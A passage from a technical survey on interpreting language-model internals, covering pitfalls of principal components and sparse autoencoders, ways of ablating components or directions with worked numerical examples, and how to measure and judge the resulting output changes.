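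Massive activations also inflate variance explained, a common measure of an SAE's quality. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but PC1 alone held almost 99.9%, and the SAEs reconstructed it very accurately. They missed 33% of the remaining variance, which holds nearly everything about the content of the text. A researcher who searches such an SAE for a feature with a particular meaning may therefore not find it.

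Parts that cancel each other can also receive high importance scores in parameter decomposition. Suppose removing two pieces of the weights together leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it. The rule that Braun and colleagues use counts both pieces as important, which is reasonable for a method meant to account for every way of removing pieces. But a piece's high causal importance may then reflect what it cancels, so a researcher who wants to interpret the piece should try removing it together with the pieces it likely cancels.

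### Small components that matter

A component can also hold little variance and still be essential. This is hard to demonstrate in a language model because nobody has a complete list of the information the model uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a much smaller network, in which the researchers chose the information themselves.

The network received a string of binary inputs and had to answer two yes-or-no questions about them. One could be answered from a simple weighted sum of the inputs, while the other required a complicated combination of them (a basic example is whether exactly one of two inputs is on). After training, the network answered both perfectly, even on inputs it had never seen. The researchers then examined the last layer before the answers, from which the network read each answer in the same way, with one linear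 step.

The easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. In a plot of the leading principal components, the states clustered clearly by the easy answer and showed no obvious sign of the hard one. A researcher who removed PC1 would probably have found a meaningful component, but one who looked only at the first few components would have missed half of what the network does.

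Part of the gap arises because networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and the patterns they learn first take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed. Most of the rest arises because a network can compute a complicated pattern in several ways, which spreads the relevant activity over more directions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases toward patterns that are more common in the training data, and in transformers as well as in this simpler kind of network. They measured the tenfold gap on one small, artificial task, so it is not an estimate of the gap in a language model.

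In their work on truth directions, Poulis and colleagues trained a linear probe at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true from false statements of a given kind. They then compared the share of variance along the probe's direction with the share along the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it.

| Statements | Truth direction | Largest direction at right angles |
|---|---|---|
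| One arithmetic step ("37 + 15 = 52") | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Three arithmetic steps | 0.5% | 28.2% |
| A city and its country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| The same with "not" | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting cities in a list of five | 1.1% | 42.6% |

Averaged over all nine kinds of statement, the probe's direction held 7.5% of the variance, against 26.9% for the largest other direction. The one-step sums are the strongest example, because true and false sums were clearly separable along a direction with 1% of the variance, while another direction held over thirty times as much. For the three-step sums the probe worked poorly, so the 0.5% may only mean that it failed to find a good direction.

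However, truth directions sometimes hold a lot of variance. For the negated and the joined city facts, they held more than any direction at right angles to them. This may be partly because, when every text is a short statement about where a city lies, truth is one of the few things that vary between texts. Truth would presumably account for a smaller share of the variance in ordinary prose, where topic, style and much else also vary.

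Poulis and colleagues show how easily someone ranking directions by variance could overlook one with 1% of the variance. They did not ablate the directions or study the model's answers, so their results do not show that the model uses such a direction.

The same work shows that choosing a direction by labels instead of variance can also mislead. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities labelled the negated ones almost exactly backwards. It had presumably learned something like "this city goes with this country", which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. In the middle layers, the probe did generalise to negated statements. Testing only on plain statements would not have revealed that the direction from the earlier layers didn't represent truth.

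### Checks before the removal

The first check is to list the tokens that contain the most of the proposed direction, and their positions. If these are mainly first tokens, special markers or punctuation, the direction probably reflects massive activations. Another sign is that most of the direction's length lies in two or three of its several thousand entries. It then helps to recompute the components without the suspicious tokens. Since massive activations can occur at any position, a limit on state length catches more of them than a rule about positions. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan discarded the 0.8% of tokens whose states were more than five times the median length, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 99.7% to 2.9%.

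The states also need centring, which means subtracting the average state before the analysis. Without it, the leading direction may mostly point from zero towards the average. Even after centring, the two directions can be close, because extreme tokens pull the average towards themselves. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 of the centred states had a cosine of 0.95 with the average. The average should therefore come from the same tokens as the components, and a researcher who leaves out the extreme tokens should recompute both.

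The component should also reappear when the data changes. A principal component should reappear with other texts and passage lengths, and a difference between class averages should reappear with sentences that keep the label but change the wording, as the negated city facts do. An SAE feature should also reappear after retraining the SAE with a different random seed. Where retraining takes too much compute, excluding features that overlap with PC1 is a reasonable substitute. These checks don't guarantee that the component means what the researcher thinks, but they prevent the researcher from running a removal experiment on something that exists only in one sample or one training run.

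A claim that a component is dominant should specify the measure, the layer and the tokens. For example, others can check the claim that PC1 holds 97% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2, over all tokens in passages of up to 128 tokens. "The dominant direction in GPT-2" is ambiguous because it could equally refer to the PC1 computed after dropping the first token, and that PC1 holds 4% of the variance.

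## Removing the component: the operations and what each leaves in place

Ablating a component means replacing it with another value, even if that value is zero, because every later step in the model needs a full list of numbers. The choice of value determines which information the ablation deletes, and sometimes whether the component looks important.

### Replacing the output of a part

On a text x, a part such as an attention head adds its output a(x), a list of numbers, to the residual stream. There are four common replacements for a(x).

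| Operation | Replacement for a(x) | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | The average output over a reference set of texts | Whatever is the same for all texts in the set |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), the output on another text x′ drawn at random | Whatever x and x′ have in common |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the model's predictions least | A constant found by training |

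The component's output on a text x is a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average output over the reference set and δ(x) is the deviation from that average for this text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero ablation, which removes both μ and δ(x), with mean ablation, which removes only δ(x). Resample ablation keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with the deviation for another text.

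Suppose one number in a head's output is 7 after favourable film reviews and 3 after hostile ones, so it averages 5. Mean ablation sets it to 5 for every review. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which no review produces. Resampling sets it to 7 or 3 at random, so half of the favourable reviews get the value for a hostile one. In all three cases the number no longer carries information about the current review, but the later layers receive quite different inputs.

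The part that mean and resample ablation keep can matter a lot. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, discuss the same kind of two-name sentence that Ahmad and colleagues gave to GPT-2 Small. In every sentence in the set, the next word should be a name. Mean ablation over the set therefore keeps the information that a name comes next and removes only the information about which name it is. Zero ablation removes both. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task is being studied.

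Miller and colleagues show this most clearly with a tiny transformer whose weights come from compiling a program instead of training, so its algorithm is known. At each position in a string, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every string, so the connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves them intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys them. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods on this model. The methods used resampling but were scored against the connections needed under zero ablation, so all three seemed to miss some of the right connections. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the connections needed under resampling, all three were perfect.

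### Lost information and misleading information

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. It can delete information the model needed, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure, or it can insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, a resampled value may make a favourable review look hostile, or it may contradict the rest of the state and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

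Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. Let M(x) be the model's normal prediction, M(x; a) its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L a measure of how far apart two predictions are. The replacement is the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over the texts x.

Li and Janson use gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, to find a*, the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the current text can do less. Zero and the mean are constants themselves, so they can at best equal a*. Resampling uses many values, and its damage is the average of the damage each value does, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Since a* also carries no information about the text, any extra damage from these other methods must come from spoofing.

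The excess can be large. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small one at a time on the task of choosing between two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from setting the output to zero, not from losing the information it carried.

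The constant used in optimal ablation depends on the texts used to find it, so it can push the model toward an answer that most of them share. If nine in ten reviews are favourable, the best constant will probably push the model toward "great", and a sentiment component will look less important than it is. Using equal numbers of favourable and hostile reviews avoids this.

The replacement can also come from a matched text, such as the same sentence with other names. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation. It disturbs the model little because the two texts are otherwise almost identical. For the median component, it did only slightly more damage than optimal ablation. But every text needs a suitable match, and the choice of match affects what the test measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give the example of replacing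 a name with a random one. This tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name.

Replacing activations with real ones from other inputs can damage a model more than replacing them with zeros. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced a random half of the individual numbers inside the attention heads of Mistral 7B. The model's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zeros, 50% with means and 51% with each number's most common value. With values from unrelated inputs it fell to between 18% and 27%, and in this model fluent generated text, not random characters, gave the lowest accuracy. Most of the numbers were centred near zero, which is why zeros and means did about equally well.

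### Removing a direction from the state

The same choice arises for a direction u in the residual stream. The formula from the graph-paper example, often called projection, sets the amount of u to zero:

h′ = h − (h · u) u.

The mean-preserving form sets it to the average amount instead. If m is the average state, then

h′ = h − ((h − m) · u) u.

An example shows how different the two can be. Let the average state be m = (10, 0) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). Text A has the state (10, 1) and text B has (10, −1). The amount of u is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8 in A, 5.2 in B, and 6 in the average state.

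| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original state | (10, 1), length 10.05 | (10, −1), length 10.05 |
| Plain projection subtracts | 6.8u | 5.2u |
| Result | (5.92, −4.44), length 7.40 | (6.88, −5.16), length 8.60 |
| Mean-preserving form subtracts | 0.8u | −0.8u |
| Result | (9.52, 0.36), length 9.53 | (10.48, −0.36), length 10.49 |

Plain projection removes 6.8 units from A, of which 6 are common to every text and only 0.8 are specific to A. The mean-preserving form subtracts only the 0.8. For B it subtracts −0.8u, which adds 0.8 units and brings B up to the average.

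If a text is unrelated to the concept and its state is exactly the average, (10, 0), the mean-preserving form leaves that state unchanged, but plain projection moves it 6 units, to (6.4, −4.8). During training, the later layers always received states with about 6 units of u, so they may well depend on that amount. Plain projection can therefore damage grammar or factual recall even if the differences along u concern only sentiment. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) uses the mean-preserving form for this reason. A model that would perform well with the component along u fixed at a typical value can perform badly with it set to zero, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the direction carries important information.

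The removals of PC1 from Llama-3.1-8B showed that the average has to suit the token position as well as the layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) computes a separate average for each token position for mean ablation.

The choice of reference texts matters too. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) replaces activations with their average over grammatical sentences only. This is a reasonable way to test what happens when a unit always has the value typical of grammatical text. But averaging over favourable reviews only would steer the model instead of just removing the component, because it would push every hostile review towards the favourable side.

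### What remains of the concept

Neither form makes A and B the same. The original difference A − B is (0, 2). After either operation it is (−0.96, 0.72), with length 1.2, so 60% of the distance between the two texts remains. This happens because u points only partly along the original difference. If c is the cosine of the angle between u and the original difference, removal leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the distance. Here c is 0.8, so the fraction is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6.

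The fraction of the distance between classes that remains after removal shrinks slowly as the estimate of the direction improves. A cosine of 0.95 between the estimated and true directions leaves 31% of the distance, and 0.99 leaves 14%. If the texts within each class vary little along the remaining difference, 14% can be enough for a later layer to tell the classes apart. For instance, information about a text's language can remain after the removal of a direction that separates languages. When removal has no effect, the model may not use the concept, or much of the concept may still be there.

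The usual remedy is to remove several directions, which together span a subspace. The subtraction is the same as for the top principal components of Llama 2. In matrix form it is h′ = Ph, with P = I − UUᵀ. The columns of U are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the rest, and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Li and Janson use the mean-preserving version, h′ = m + P(h − m), in one of their experiments. In the example, removing u and the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), takes both A and B to (10, 0), which erases the difference between them along with everything else the plane contained.

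*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) assumes that all the information about a concept lies within some subspace, and trains a projection to remove it. The method pushes the learned matrix toward an orthogonal projection like P because that leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The assumption may be false, and removing each additional direction is likely to remove other information too. Removing two or three directions from a state with several thousand dimensions leaves nearly all of the dimensions in place, but it can still change the state a lot if those directions account for most of its length.

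### How normalisation spreads the change

Removing a direction changes the length of the state, and this affects the parts of the state that the formula leaves alone. The rescaling before each block usually follows a rule such as RMSNorm, which divides every entry by

√(average of the squared entries + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If the state gets shorter, the divisor gets smaller and everything that remains gets larger.

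If A has a third entry of 2 that is unrelated to u, its state is (10, 1, 2), and the third entry is 19.5% of the state's length. Plain projection leaves the entry at 2 but shortens the state, which raises the share to 26.1%. The next block therefore receives a value about a third larger. With the mean-preserving form, the value is only about 5% larger.

The effect is extreme for the massive activations described earlier. In a state like (1000, 3, −2), the second entry makes up 0.3% of the length. Setting the first entry to zero raises that share to 83%, so the next block receives an enlarged copy of entries that were negligible before.

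Normalisation can also erase the difference between A and B in two dimensions. After plain projection, both lie on the line through (0.8, −0.6), at distances of 7.4 and 8.6 from zero. Rescaling removes the difference in distance, so the next block receives the same input for both. After the mean-preserving form, they point in slightly different directions and remain distinct. The states merge completely only because the example has two dimensions; with the third entry, some difference survives rescaling in either case. The distance between two states after projection is therefore only a rough guide to the difference that later layers receive.

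Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the role of the state's length in seven language models. They first trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the state's direction did almost as well as probes given the whole state, while probes given only its length were close to chance. So these concepts are encoded in the state's direction.

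But the length did affect fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva turned each state towards a concept until the cosine was 0.7, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. Raising the factor from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity about 1.8-fold. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the cross-entropy, so this is a drop of about 0.6 in cross-entropy. The effect on the concept stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the factors.

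One suggested explanation is that a longer state has more room for information besides the concept. Another possible explanation is that the residual stream is additive. Rescaling removes the extra length from the next block's input, but later blocks' updates are now smaller relative to the running total, so a disturbed update does less harm. By the same reasoning, a removal that shortens the state gives more weight to everything that later layers add. The experiment involved steering at a single layer, three quarters of the way through each model, so the effect size may not carry over to ablation. A researcher can check whether the change in length matters by repeating the removal and then stretching the state back to its original length.

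### One layer or all, one position or all

Removing u at layer 12 clears it from the running total at that point, but a later layer can recompute it and add it back if the information is still available at other positions or in other directions. Removing u after every layer prevents this, but it is a much larger intervention, needs a separate average for each layer, and assumes that u means the same thing throughout the model. That assumption can be false, since the truth directions in the previous section worked differently in early and middle layers.

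The choice of token positions raises a similar issue. If a researcher edits only the last token of a review, the words "incredible" and "enjoyed" keep their original states, and attention heads in later layers can copy sentiment from them to the last token. This edit therefore tests only whether the model depends on what has already reached the last token. Editing every position tests whether the model depends on u anywhere at that layer, but it also changes the first token, where massive activations often occur. Leaving that token unedited, or using a separate average for each position, avoids this problem. When the model generates free text, the researcher must also decide whether to continue the edit as it writes. Aparin and Gaintseva, for example, edited every token position throughout generation.

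Even within a single layer, the place of the edit matters. An attention block computes each head's output separately, then multiplies all the outputs by one matrix, the output projection, which mixes them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head's numbers before the projection with zeroing the same slots after it. After the mixing, each slot contains something from every head, so the second method doesn't remove any particular head, although it is a natural way to write the code. On a copying task, the effects of the two methods across 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. When the edit was made before the projection, the ranking was almost the same on a second set of data.

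Ablating a head changes what every later part of the model receives from it. A researcher can instead ablate a single connection, which changes what only one later part receives. This choice can greatly affect the results of testing a circuit, a small set of parts and connections meant to account for most of a model's performance on a task. The standard test ablates everything outside the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in two ways in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using Pythia models that had to repeat a token from earlier in the text. Keeping only the chosen connections was the stricter test. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the chosen parts, because many connections supposedly outside the circuit remained in use.

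Removing many components at once makes the result harder to interpret. Each replacement may be harmless alone, but together they can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and random noise in particular can move a model away from its usual activations. Such a state may also activate routes through the model that ordinary text leaves inactive.

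### Partial doses and sudden jumps

Removal doesn't have to be complete. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) uses the formula

h′ = h − α (h · u) u,

where α runs from 0, no change, to 1, full projection. The edited states in that experiment go straight to the final step that produces the output. The results therefore concern whether that step uses the direction, not whether the layers do. The mean-preserving version replaces h · u with (h − m) · u. With α = 0.5, A would keep 0.4 of its 0.8 units above the average. With α = 2, A would end up 0.8 units below the average, where B started, so doses above 1 reverse the concept instead of removing it. For a whole part, the equivalent is a mixture of the original output and the replacement.

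Plotting the effect against α gives a dose curve. In trained models this curve is often far from a straight line, so half the dose may not produce half the effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the states of two texts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final state had moved.

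One pair of texts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". The first would naturally continue with a word like "quiet", and the second with a word like "a". For such pairs, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For pairs with nearly the same meaning, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a fairly even rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the space of states contains stable regions where the output hardly depends on the exact state. They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while the curves for models with random weights were almost straight lines. They saw similar curves in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

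An attention head can show how a steady change produces a jump. Suppose the head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score exceeds the second's by 10 − 20α. Softmax then gives the first token a weight of

1 / (1 + *e*^−(10 − 20α)).

The attention weight is over 0.999 at α = 0, 0.98 at α = 0.3, 0.5 at α = 0.5, and 0.02 at α = 0.7. The score changes at a constant rate, but nearly all of the change in attention happens between α = 0.3 and α = 0.7. A model has many such steps in a row, and each can make the change more abrupt.

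The generated text can also jump when the logits shift steadily, because the most probable word changes all at once. A dose curve should therefore use logit differences or probabilities. Janiak and colleagues saw the jumps in the final state, before the model outputs a word, so word selection does not explain them.

Later work on steering also suggests caution with large edits. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measures how often an edit makes an intended topic appear in the output. This success rate rose with the size of the edit and then levelled off. Aparin and Gaintseva found that much of the damage to fluency came at high strengths, especially when they kept the length of the state fixed. Beyond a certain size, then, a larger edit may add little to the intended effect and do much more damage.

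A removal test at one dose is therefore weak evidence either way. If a full removal changes nothing, the state may have stayed within its stable region. If it changes a great deal, the state may have crossed a boundary that many other changes of the same size would also have crossed. Plain projection is more likely to cross such a boundary because it moved A by 6.8 units, while the mean-preserving form moved it by 0.8.

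### How much conclusions depend on the replacement

The clearest early evidence comes from a circuit for choosing between two names, which other researchers had identified by hand in GPT-2 Small. In the original test, they ablated everything outside the circuit and found that 87% of the logit difference remained. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small variations. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating only those outside the circuit. Cutting connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores. When the cuts were specific to token positions, which was the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone produced a larger logit difference in favour of the right name than the full model did.

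Li and Janson found that how good this circuit looks also depends on the replacement used. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage than the one researchers had found by hand, so the researchers seemed to have done well. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, even smaller circuits did 84–85% less damage than the hand-found one, which would suggest that the researchers had missed much of what matters.

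Checks from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed, and in several of them zero and mean ablation gave similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems by 41 points under zero ablation and 36 under mean ablation. General performance fell by 1 point in both cases. Li and Subramani removed circuits for six tasks from five models, and the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected the neurons.

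*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its main comparison with a third rule, mean ablation. Removing the neurons for one domain lowered accuracy in that domain by 1.8 to 8.0 points and elsewhere by about 0.6, so the neurons still looked specialised. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that changing the rule altered the size of its main effect in GPT-2 Small but not the sign. Claims about which component matters more are therefore probably safer than claims about how much it matters.

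Other results did not hold under a different ablation rule. *Thinking Sparks!* compares heads that seemed to serve reasoning with heads from the base model. Under mean ablation, removing either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the groups looked similar. The paper therefore relies on zero ablation, which it describes as a deliberately aggressive test of switching the heads off completely. That test is legitimate, but the difference it shows between the groups may partly reflect the loss of the heads' average output rather than anything they compute about a particular problem.

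*Circuit Condensation* (2026) normally takes its replacement values from a matched text. When it used averages instead, circuits for a programming task scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. The circuits most sensitive to the choice of replacement tended to be those tested with a larger share of the model ablated, which is consistent with small disturbances adding up.

*MIB* compares methods for finding circuits. Circuits found with counterfactual ablation scored higher than those found with mean or optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues note that this is expected, because the benchmark also used counterfactual ablation to score the circuits. The result therefore does not show that counterfactual ablation is the best rule in general.

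*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* suggests when the choice between zero and mean ablation will matter. The effects of the two operations had correlations of at least 0.988 in five model families, but 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. The average activations in the five families were almost exactly zero, so the two operations did practically the same thing, while GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero.

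A researcher can make the same check for a direction before running the model again by comparing m · u with the spread of h · u around it. If m · u is close to zero, plain projection and the mean-preserving form are nearly identical. In the example, m · u was 6 and the deviations were only 0.8, so the two forms differed. Dominant components of raw states often have a mean that is large relative to their spread. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 points almost the same way as the average state, so plain projection would remove most of what all the states have in common.

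## Deciding whether the change in output is coherent

The researcher must decide whether the altered model's outputs differ from the original's in the way that the component's proposed meaning predicts. Several measures give the size of the difference, but a model that has stopped judging films and one that produces incoherent text can get the same score on any one of them.

### Measures of the next token

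The logit difference compares two words that the researcher chose beforehand, such as "great" and "terrible". When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust it most, as they explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. One reason is that a given update to the residual stream shifts the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the other layers have added. The change in probability depends on the starting point. Adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% or from 30% to 76%. The two measures can therefore point to different parts of a model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that in an experiment on recalling facts with GPT-2 XL, the last token of the sentence's subject stood out much more by probability than by logit difference.

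Task accuracy is easier to interpret but coarser. In the task of choosing between two names, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. If a removal lowered the difference to 1, the right name would be only 2.7 times as probable, but accuracy would not change because the right name would still be more probable than the wrong one.

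Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and removing the component turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 70%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) measures flips, the share of answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which is 20% here. This measure leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

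Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole vocabulary. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) its probability after the removal, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. A logit difference can rise or fall, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out, whereas KL increases with any departure from the original. That makes it good at detecting change and useless for telling what kind of change it is.

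Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and consider three possible results of a removal after a favourable review.

| | "great" | "terrible" | "purple" | Logit difference, "great" minus "terrible" | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Verdict reversed | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | 0.44 |
| "Purple" takes over | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.44 |
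| No preference left | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |

When the verdict reverses, KL is 0.6 × ln 3 − 0.2 × ln 3 = 0.4 × ln 3, or about 0.44 nats. KL is the same when "purple" becomes the most likely word instead, because the sum has the same two terms, one of them for a different word. But only the reversed verdict reads as a change of sentiment, while the other result is nonsense.

A removal that deletes only sentiment should produce the last row, where the verdicts are equally likely and the model still predicts one of them. This row has the smallest KL of the three, so ranking removals by KL would put the cleanest result last. The logit difference can't distinguish this result from one where "purple" becomes the most likely output, because it compares only the verdicts and is 0 in both cases.

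Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive in patching, where general damage changes the logit difference by making a model's answers more uniform. They recommend looking at the probability of each answer separately. Adding the two probabilities also helps. "Great" and "terrible" have a combined probability of 0.8 in the original and in the clean result, but only 0.4 when probability shifts to "purple".

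Many answers can change even when KL is small. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that the share of changed answers grows roughly with the square root of KL, at least while KL is small. Reducing KL to a quarter would then only halve the number of changed answers. The share also depends on how many answers were nearly tied with an alternative to begin with. These results come from models compressed to save memory, so the exact relationship may differ for ablation.

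### Measures of longer text

Researchers may measure the altered model's perplexity on text that people wrote to see how much worse its predictions have become overall. Because perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, it can miss a complete failure on a rare kind of word. If one token in a thousand is a word expressing a verdict on a film, and the removal raises the cross-entropy on those tokens by 2, that alone raises the average by only 0.002.

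Alternatively, researchers have the altered model write text and measure how well a second model predicts it. Low perplexity, which means the text was easy to predict, is supposed to indicate fluency. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested this on eight models that they had steered, prompted or fine-tuned to write about a given concept. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the correlation between perplexity and fluency, as rated by another language model, was 0.

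Predictability is an unreliable measure of coherence, partly because repetitive text is easy to predict. A model that Macocco and colleagues steered towards carrots repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Good writing can also be hard to predict. For example, a fine-tuned model asked to describe a sound wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

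The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Two rounds of the carrot sentence contain 6 different words out of 20, a ratio of 0.30, while the sock sentence has 12 out of 13, or 0.92. The ratio probably did so well because these models failed mainly by repeating words. An incoherent string of random words would score close to 1. The ratio also tends to fall as texts get longer, so it can mislead if a removal changes the length of replies.

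*RangeSWA* (2026), which studies a different kind of text generator, measures how many four-word sequences recur and requires that perplexity be interpreted together with repetition. In a removal test, the natural baseline is the repetition rate of the original model's replies, since some replies, such as lists, repeat phrases for good reason.

Counting keywords is even riskier. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment that steered models toward explaining things by analogy and counted words such as "imagine". At moderate strengths, the count of analogy words rose from 0 to between 1 and 3 per reply. At a strength of 2, one version of the steering vector made Gemma use "imagine" 37 to 40 times, while quality ratings fell to between 1.0 and 1.4 on a five-point scale. Judged by keyword count alone, the collapsed text would look like the greatest success. In a removal test,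 gibberish would look like a complete removal if it contained no sentiment words.

### Ratings by a judge model

Researchers often have another language model, called a judge, rate each output. Macocco and colleagues used one to score texts 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, presence of the concept and following the instruction. They also scored a sample themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced each text. Their fluency scores matched the judge's on 1,004 of 1,188 texts and differed by two points on only 15. They agreed less on instruction following, where the judge tended to give higher scores. A judge therefore seems adequate for finding badly broken text, but less so for making fine distinctions.

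The way researchers combine the scores matters too. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) averages a concept score and a coherence score, each out of 100. A text that expresses the concept perfectly but is completely incoherent gets 50, the same as a text with 50 on both. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) combines three scores so that a zero on any of them makes the total zero. This suits a removal test better, because incoherent text often lacks the concept, and an average would give it half marks for that.

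Judges also need careful instructions. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* tells the judge not to penalise text that stops mid-sentence, since the length limit cut it off. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), the fluency judge sees only the text, without the prompt or the steering strength, so it can't mark a text down because it expects damage. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tells its judge to identify the sentiment of a text even if the text is repetitive or ungrammatical, and to answer "none" only if that is impossible. After sentiment is removed, however, readable text with no sentiment is the expected result, so the judge needs a separate answer for it.

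Even with good instructions, a judge's verdicts can shift when the text is damaged. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four judges 3,822 responses to questions such as which of two employees lacked stamina, and asked whether each response favoured one person, the other or neither. They then added typing errors or informal spellings, or removed punctuation, and asked again. At realistic noise levels, between 0.7% and 12.3% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the kind of noise. Verdicts changed from "neither" to one of the two people up to 120 times as often as they changed the other way.

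If ablated text affects a judge the way typing errors do, the judge may find sentiment in reviews that no longer express any, which would make the removal look less effective than it was. Ablated models don't usually produce typing errors, though, so the bias could be much larger or smaller for repetitive or rambling text.

Other judges react too little. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that judges scored 0.945 for staying consistent when only the surface of a text changed, but only 0.319 for responding when its meaning changed. The judges often detected that a claim had become broader but mostly missed that it had become more definite. Such a judge could therefore miss that removing a component had made a model more or less cautious.

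Evidence is mixed on whether automatic judges detect more severe damage. The *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) found that nonsensical answers easily fooled automatic judges, which also gave fairly high marks when researchers shuffled answers among questions on the same topic. But in *LongEval* (2025), a judge's score for following instructions fell from 88% to 52% as researchers replaced more sections of a paper with sections from other papers. The judge's score for redundancy hardly changed, which was correct because the replacement sections were no more repetitive.

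Because judges vary so much, it makes sense to test the judge before using it. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) proposes adding known amounts of noise and treating a judge as unreliable for the task if it doesn't react. For the sentiment test, a researcher could also include reviews with every opinion deleted by hand, to see whether the judge recognises the expected result.

### A blind test of the description

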